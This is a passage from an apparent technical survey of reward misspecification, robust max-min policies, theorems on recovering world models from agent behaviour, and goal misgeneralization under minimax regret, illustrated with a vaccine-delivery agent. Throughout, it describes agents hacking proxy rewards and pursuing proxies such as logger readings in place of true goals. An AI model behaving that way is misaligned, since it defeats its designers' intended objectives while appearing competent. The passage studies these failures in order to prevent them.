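Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks. In a traffic task, the proxy rewards speed and the true objective is a short commute. In a pandemic task, the proxy leaves out political costs. In a blood sugar task, the proxy is patients' expected costs and the true objective is a measure of health risk. In a tomato-watering task, the proxy includes a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the last task, a language model learns from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplies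 the true reward.

The table gives average results after rescaling, so that the reference policy scores zero in every column.

| Task | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | **16.9** | 12.7 | −19,600 | **−268** |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | **1.3** | −5.3 million | **−63** |
| Blood sugar | 6,000 | **6,300** | −27.5 | **−1.7** |
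| Tomatoes | **6.3** | 4.6 | −1.5 | **−1.4** |
| Language model | **8.3** | 5.4 | −1.8 | **−0.1** |

The max-min policy has a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, but a lower true reward in three. The method gives up some reward in likely cases for protection in unlikely ones, so a lower true reward is not a failure by itself. The comparison also favours ORPO because its r was set to the value that gave the highest true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models increased true reward less than either method did.

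Every max-min policy in the table has a negative worst case. A policy that copies the reference policy has a worst case of exactly zero, so it beats them all by the method's own criterion. The algorithm therefore didn't find the policy with the best worst case, and in the traffic and pandemic tasks it didn't come close. Because the worst cases are negative, the theorem guarantees only a negative minimum improvement over the reference policy, although the actual improvement was positive in all five tasks.

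The linear version did find policies with a useful guarantee. Across linear rewards built from the proxy's features, their worst case was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. They also earned more true reward than the general max-min policy in both tasks.

The results depend heavily on r. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. Seven of the nine policies earned less true reward than the reference policy, so they were hacking the reward by the definition above. A designer could have picked one of the two good policies without seeing the true reward, by choosing the r with the best worst case, 0.3. The same rule worked in the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks. In the tomato task, r = 0.2 had a better reported worst case than the 0.4 that Liu and colleagues used. Choosing 0.4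 makes sense only if one assigns values below about −300 to situations the reference policy never visits, and the reported figures exclude those situations.

In another test, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 linear rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. A designer who doesn't expect the worst reward would find this result more informative than the extreme figures in the table.

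### Objectives beyond a sum of rewards

Some objectives are not sums of single-step rewards. The vaccine agent might be judged by how well it serves the worst-served district, which depends on how it divides its deliveries over the whole year. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows the objective to be any suitably smooth function of the occupancy measure and takes the worst case over a set of such functions, usually a ball around the one used in training.

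The more general framework includes sets of reward functions and tasks with safety limits as special cases. For a limit on the share of spoiled doses, the adversary chooses how heavily to penalise each violation, and a large enough penalty makes the agent respect the limit. The general framework's guarantees are weaker. Its algorithms provably approach a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, but a very different policy might still be better. The proof for the simpler algorithm also requires the objective to be strongly concave in the adversary's choice. An ordinary set of rewards doesn't meet this condition unless the designer adds a penalty on distance from the training reward.

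### What the set and the model have to include

Planning for the worst case over a set of objectives protects the agent only if the set contains the true objective. Suppose 90% of lots have spoiled, but the agent still calculates its proxy utilities with a spoilage rate of 10%. The true utilities rank the three acts in the opposite order from the proxy. Their correlation with the proxy under the dispatchers' policy is −0.99, so no set with a positive r contains them. The mixture with a guarantee of 70 earns 19.9, less than the 32.7 earned by the dispatchers' policy.

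Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample in which somebody has measured the true reward. With 28 such measurements and a sample correlation of 0.7, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.85, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. Like a confidence region for the spoilage rate, this interval needs a sample and covers only sampling error.

The model must also include the latent variable. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the linear policies lost their positive guarantees once the adversary could use the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked. The policies' worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in the traffic task and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

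If the vaccine agent's model records only the logger's reading, every reward in its set gives the same value to shipping a lot marked "cold" whether or not the logger works, so the agent can't prepare for a stuck logger however pessimistic it is. Adding the logger's condition to the model may not fix this. If the dispatchers never handled a lot with a stuck logger, the correlation places no limit on the rewards for shipping, splitting or replacing such a lot. The adversary can then make all three rewards arbitrarily bad, so the rule doesn't rank the actions.

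The agent can use features to apply what it has learned to the new situation. If every reward is a weighted sum of potent doses, good readings and delays, an adversary that moves all the weight from readings to potency makes shipping look bad and leaves replacing acceptable. The agent then replaces the lot, as it did with the two objectives. But Liu and colleagues' linear algorithm can't make this calculation as it stands, because it has to invert a matrix of how the features vary together under the reference policy. That matrix has no inverse if two features always agree, as potency and the reading do while the loggers work.

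## How closely trained agents follow the specified objective

The rules so far take a world model and an objective as given. A designer who trains an agent usually writes neither into it. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, so the designer has to infer both from the agent's choices. If the agent performs well in enough situations, several theorems let an observer recover an approximate world model from those choices. The objective is harder to establish, because an agent can perform well throughout training while pursuing a proxy for the specified objective.

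### What an agent's switching points reveal

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what share h of lots the vaccine agent thinks spoil when they pass through the faulty depot in a hot week. With probability α the experimenter gives it one of these lots, and otherwise a lot that is certainly potent. The agent knows α but not which kind of lot it has, so its probability of spoilage is αh. It stops shipping when that probability reaches 5/9, so if it stops once α reaches 0.62, it must estimate h at about 0.9. If it still ships at α = 1, its estimate of h is below 5/9, and the experimenter can find the value by instead mixing the depot's lots with lots that are certainly spoiled.

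Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt based a general theorem on this trick, and Levine restates it. Like Friedl and colleagues, they use a causal influence diagram. The experimenter intervenes by replacing a variable's value with some function of it, or by hiding some observations from the agent. The agent knows the intervention and chooses a policy in response. If its regret is at most δ under every such intervention, then for almost all diagrams the policies it chooses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's maximum error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

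The vaccine example shows where that proportion comes from. Shipping and splitting differ by less than 1 whenever the probability of spoilage is within 0.022 of 5/9, so an agent with a regret of up to 1 may switch anywhere in that range. If h is 0.9, the experimenter's estimate of it will lie between about 0.87 and 0.94. Allowing a regret of 2 roughly doubles that interval.

A thermostat does not meet the theorem's condition because it works only while the equipment around it stays the same. If somebody wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools a cold room further. Its success is therefore not evidence that it has a model of that equipment.

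The calculation also needs the agent's utility function. Another agent might believe that only 45% of the depot's lots spoil but switch at the same α, because its utility function makes it stop shipping at half the usual risk. Levine points out that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the model and the goal from behaviour, even in principle. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment variables that determine its score, and that the experimenter can query the policy exactly and without limit. It is an open problem how many experiments it would take if each returned only a sampled action.

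### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for tasks with many steps. Their agent stays in one environment but can be given many goals. It observes the state and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

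Suppose the agent achieves every goal of depth up to n with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose early. Suppose a refrigerated truck's cooling unit fails in 10% of the weeks it runs, and a mechanic can repair it. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If the agent turns left at the start, it succeeds when the unit fails in at most k of the next 50 weeks of running. If it turns right, it succeeds when the unit fails in more than k of them. The chance of more than four failures is 57% and the chance of more than five is 38%, so a good agent turns right for every k up to 4 and left from 5 onwards. The experimenter observes only which way the agent turns, and estimates the failure rate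 by dividing 5, the k at which the agent switches to left, by 50, which gives 10%.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.1 | Largest error if P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.0067 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.0045 |

On very long tasks, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must have a fairly good model of common events. But with a depth of 50 and δ = 0.1, the error for a rare event with a probability of 0.001 can be nearly seven times that probability, so the agent may not know that the event can happen at all. A robust planner has to account for such events, but an agent can be competent without having learned about them.

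An agent that cares only about the next step does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate goals cannot be used to derive a useful bound on any transition probability. To choose between two ways of reaching a state in one step, an agent has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

One experiment tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to reach. Accurate recovery therefore seems to depend more on an agent's typical performance than on the worst-case performance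 the theorem requires, at least in an environment this small.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults such a model when it plans.

An agent also needs to know less to pursue many goals than to cope with many changes to its environment. While the temperature loggers work, a vaccine lot's potency and its logger's reading always agree. An agent could pursue any goal about either of them without knowing which one causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. It needs to know this only when somebody jams a logger. Richens and colleagues make the same point about any two variables that change together. It matters for the vaccine agent because jamming a logger also makes the proxy differ from the intended objective.

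### Agents that see only part of the world

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that sees the whole state and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions. For an agent that may randomise, the failure rate δ must be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin between turning left and turning right, which always gives it at least half the best chance of success and tells the experimenter nothing. With n repetitions of the action being tested, the error is at most

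√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For the truck, with 50 repetitions and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.085. At δ = 0.4 it gives 0.12.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The experimenter could offer the truck's agent a choice between "the unit fails next time" and "the unit works s times in a row". If the failure rate is 10%, the agent prefers the run of successes when s is at most 21 and the single failure when s is 22 or more, so the rate must lie between about 0.099 and 0.103. In general, the method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

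The bound for agents that randomise still holds when the agent can't see the whole state, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is because, after the first turn, the best way to achieve the goals is to act at random until the required events have happened, so the agent has no use for its observations. It uses its knowledge only in the first turn, and may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result depends on the agent having unlimited time and might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

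The goals in this theorem also refer to real states. An agent that performs well on goals about potency must know how often lots spoil, whether or not it can see them spoil. But training an agent on such goals requires somebody to check potency. If nobody can, the agent's goals must refer to things people observe, such as logger readings, and it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes does not say which transition probabilities an observer could still recover in that case.

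### Bets on observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) answers part of this question. Each test has a sequence of actions and an event that may appear in the resulting observations, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen. Regret is how far the agent's chance of winning falls below the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance. Only the average regret over many tests has to be low.

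An agent with low average regret rarely bets on the wrong side when the odds are clear. If every event in the tests has a probability above 0.75 or below 0.25, an agent with an average regret of 2% bets on the wrong side at most 3% of the time. But these bets show only which side the agent thinks is more likely. An agent makes the same bet whether it puts the chance of a "warm" reading at 60% or 90%. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, that have different probabilities but the same best bets, so even a record of perfect bets could not distinguish the two environments.

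To recover the probability, the experimenter can offer the agent a choice between the event and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, repeating the offer for many values of λ. The estimate is the share of offers in which the agent picks the event. With K evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten values, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 1%.

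Nayebi's method recovers probabilities of observations, not of hidden states, and different hidden processes can produce the same observations. The same limit applies to what the agent must remember. Suppose two lots both have a "cold" reading, but one passed through the faulty depot in a hot week. If a laboratory will test both lots later, an agent that bets well on the results has to remember which route each took. If the only later observations are readings from loggers stuck on "cold", the same bets work for both lots, so the agent can achieve low regret without remembering the route. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

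The lottery method can also measure the width of an agent's credal set when the agent faces unknown probabilities. Suppose an agent follows maxmin expected utility, with a credal set for spoilage that runs from 0.05 to 0.7. It prefers the lottery to a bet on "spoiled" once λ exceeds 0.05, and to a bet on "potent", whose lowest probability is 0.3, once λ exceeds 0.3. These two thresholds add up to 0.35, whereas those of an agent with a single probability would add up to 1. The shortfall of 0.65 is the width of the credal set.

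Nayebi considers the method attractive for advanced AI agents in open-ended settings because it needs no assumptions about how the environment works. The *Epistemic Traps* experiments recorded only actions, which can't show whether a language model acts on one probability or on a range. Offering the model both bets would show this. But the bound on the error wouldn't apply to an agent that acts on a range. If 10% of lots spoil, the maxmin agent turns down a bet it would win 90% of the time for a lottery it would win 31% of the time, so its regret is high. Yet it may have learned just as much as an agent that acts on one probability and only be more cautious.

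### Predicting the agent somewhere new

All these methods let the experimenter set the tests. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who can only watch the agent in its usual environment learns less. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are exactly right there. They then ask what the agent will do after somebody fixes one of the variables.

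In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a treatment succeeds also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can take two values. The system then chooses for new patients, who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one of those values.

| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 40% | 60% |
| With the other drug, if the agent has the first model | 20% | 80% |
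| With the other drug, if the agent has the second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything that happened in training. Only 40% of those patients naturally had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the data don't show how the other 60% would respond if the drug gave them that blood pressure. The observer can work out only that the agent's estimate of B's success rate is between 40 percentage points below A's and 80 points above it, so the agent might choose either treatment.

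Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total-variation distance of 0.1, the range is −55 to 88 points. If the agent has instead learned a proxy that counts at least 90% of successes as successes, the range is −64 to 82 points. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the range is −100 to 100 points, regardless of the amount of training data. Training in more kinds of environment narrows the range, and so does knowing which variables share hidden causes.

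The same bounds apply to the vaccine agent with a logger stuck on "cold". Among lots that pass through the faulty depot in a hot week, 10% have a good reading while the loggers work. Shipping those earns 100, but the record has no data on what shipping the other 90% would earn with a good reading. An observer can therefore conclude only that the agent values shipping between 10 and 100. Shipping is worth 10 if the agent's objective is potent doses and 100 if it is good readings, and the clinics' scores fit both objectives. Replacing is worth 40, so the observer can't predict whether the agent will ship or replace.

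On ordinary routes, 90% of lots have a good reading anyway, so with a stuck logger the value of shipping is between 90 and 100. The observer can predict that the agent will ship because both objectives recommend it.

### How rare the separating cases can be

Designers can reduce this uncertainty by including some lots with stuck loggers in training, provided they can reward the agent correctly on those lots. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such cases an agent needs. It calls each possible version of the environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. A vaccine lot with a working logger is non-distinguishing,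 and a spoiled lot with a stuck logger is distinguishing.

Standard training draws levels from a fixed distribution and increases the agent's average return. The paper's first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and that training may end with any policy within ε of the highest average return. If α is no larger than ε, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels is C-distinguishing, that policy's average return on them all is more than β × C below the best possible.

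When a lot comes from the faulty depot and has a stuck logger, shipping it earns 10 points, while replacing it would have earned 40. An agent that trusts the reading therefore loses 30 points on each such lot. If 1% of training lots are like this, the agent loses an average of 0.3 points per lot, and training may stop before removing such a small loss. If half of the lots after deployment are like this, the average loss rises to 15 points per lot.

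The second theorem replaces the average with Savage's rule. The training objective is to minimize the policy's largest expected regret when an adversary picks the levels. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible value is also within ε of the best average return after deployment, whatever the new distribution of levels. This follows because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has no regret in any level, and the smallest possible maximum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level and in every mixture of levels.

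The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the level, because training against an adversary doesn't give it that information. The smallest achievable maximum is then added to ε. For the agent that can't tell whether its vaccine is potent or spoiled, that maximum is 22.2 points, even if the agent can randomise.

Both theorems describe what training may produce. The first doesn't imply that training will find the policy that pursues the proxy, because that depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to favour. So Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments.

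### Three grid worlds

In each of their three tasks, a simulated mouse moves through randomly generated mazes.

| Task | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish are apart |
| Keys and chests | Use keys to open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

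The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only. All the agents used the same kind of neural network and learning algorithm, but they differed in how the training procedure chose levels.

Domain randomisation draws levels from the fixed distribution. The other two methods keep a collection of levels in which the agent seems to have high regret, and train it on those. Prioritised level replay adds only levels drawn from the fixed distribution. ACCEL, the more flexible method, also makes small random changes to levels in the collection and keeps the changed versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

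Both adversaries require a value for the agent's regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried two ways of finding that return. The practical one uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other computes the exact maximum with a program written for these mazes, which a designer wouldn't have for most real tasks.

In the corner and keys tasks, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed could still get through mazes, since they did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return on distinguishing levels. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish task.

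The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them produced the right behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It usually started with few distinguishing levels, but once it found one, it could fill its collection with variations of that level.

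In the keys task, however, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used estimated regret. An agent in a level with ten keys and three chests rarely achieves a high return by chance, because there are so few chests. The highest return it has seen is then far below the best possible, so its estimated regret is low even though its real regret is high. The adversary therefore selects too few of the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL appears to have made this error worse by producing more levels like those with high estimated regret.

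These results support the second theorem's central idea, but they don't show that current methods find the policy it describes. In the main experiments, neither method could find distinguishing levels when the original distribution contained none. In a further test, the researchers let ACCEL make changes that create distinguishing levels, and it could then prevent the failure even when the original share was 0%. So the levels the adversary can reach matter more than the share of distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

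### Why the worst-case return is not enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that maximin, which trains an agent for the highest worst-case return, can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy if the best possible return is low in some levels. Maximin therefore does not give the same protection as minimax regret, even though both train the agent on its hardest cases.

Consider a maze in which walls completely surround the cheese. No policy can earn anything there.

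| Level | Return of a mouse that seeks the cheese | Return of a mouse that goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | **0** | 1 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return can always choose the walled maze, where both mice earn 0, so the agent has no reason to learn where the cheese is. Regret in that maze is zero because no mouse could earn more there, so an adversary that maximises regret moves the cheese away from the corner.

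A level where the best possible return is low but above zero causes the same problem as an impossible one. If the best return in one level is 0.1, a policy can score as low as 0.1 in every other level without lowering its worst case. This matters more in training than in a single choice, because a large collection of generated levels will nearly always include some where even the best return is low. Removing those levels would help, but the designer would have to calculate the best return in each level, which is also the difficult part of calculating regret.

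### When the reward is wrong in the separating cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent on distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct. This is easy in the mazes because the program stores the cheese's location. They acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

The vaccine agent's clinics have this problem because they score deliveries by logger readings. If the agent replaces a spoiled lot whose logger is stuck, as the clinics would want, it scores 40 instead of the 100 it would get for shipping the lot, so its recorded regret is 60. If such lots make up 1% of training, this behaviour lowers the agent's average score under domain randomisation by only 0.6 points, and training might not change it. A regret-based adversary would find these lots and train the agent on them repeatedly, stopping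 only when the agent ships them.

The second theorem applies to whatever reward the designer supplies. It rules out the policy that pursues the proxy when the reward is correct, and the one that pursues potent doses when the reward is the clinics' scores. Regret-based training therefore makes the agent follow the specified objective more closely, which helps only if that objective is right in the cases the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will be better adversaries and so provide better protection. But a better adversary would also find more cases in which a faulty reward favours the wrong act.

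Finding the suspect lots is an advantage if a laboratory can test some of them, because the designer can then correct the reward there. If nobody can test them, the impossibility theorem applies again, and correct feedback everywhere else leaves both kinds of agent possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels. Whenever the route and the reading conflict, the vaccine agent could calculate its regret under both objectives instead of relying on the clinics' score. If the designer had thought of both objectives, training would then lead the agent to split a suspect lot, as minimax regret over the two objectives did earlier.
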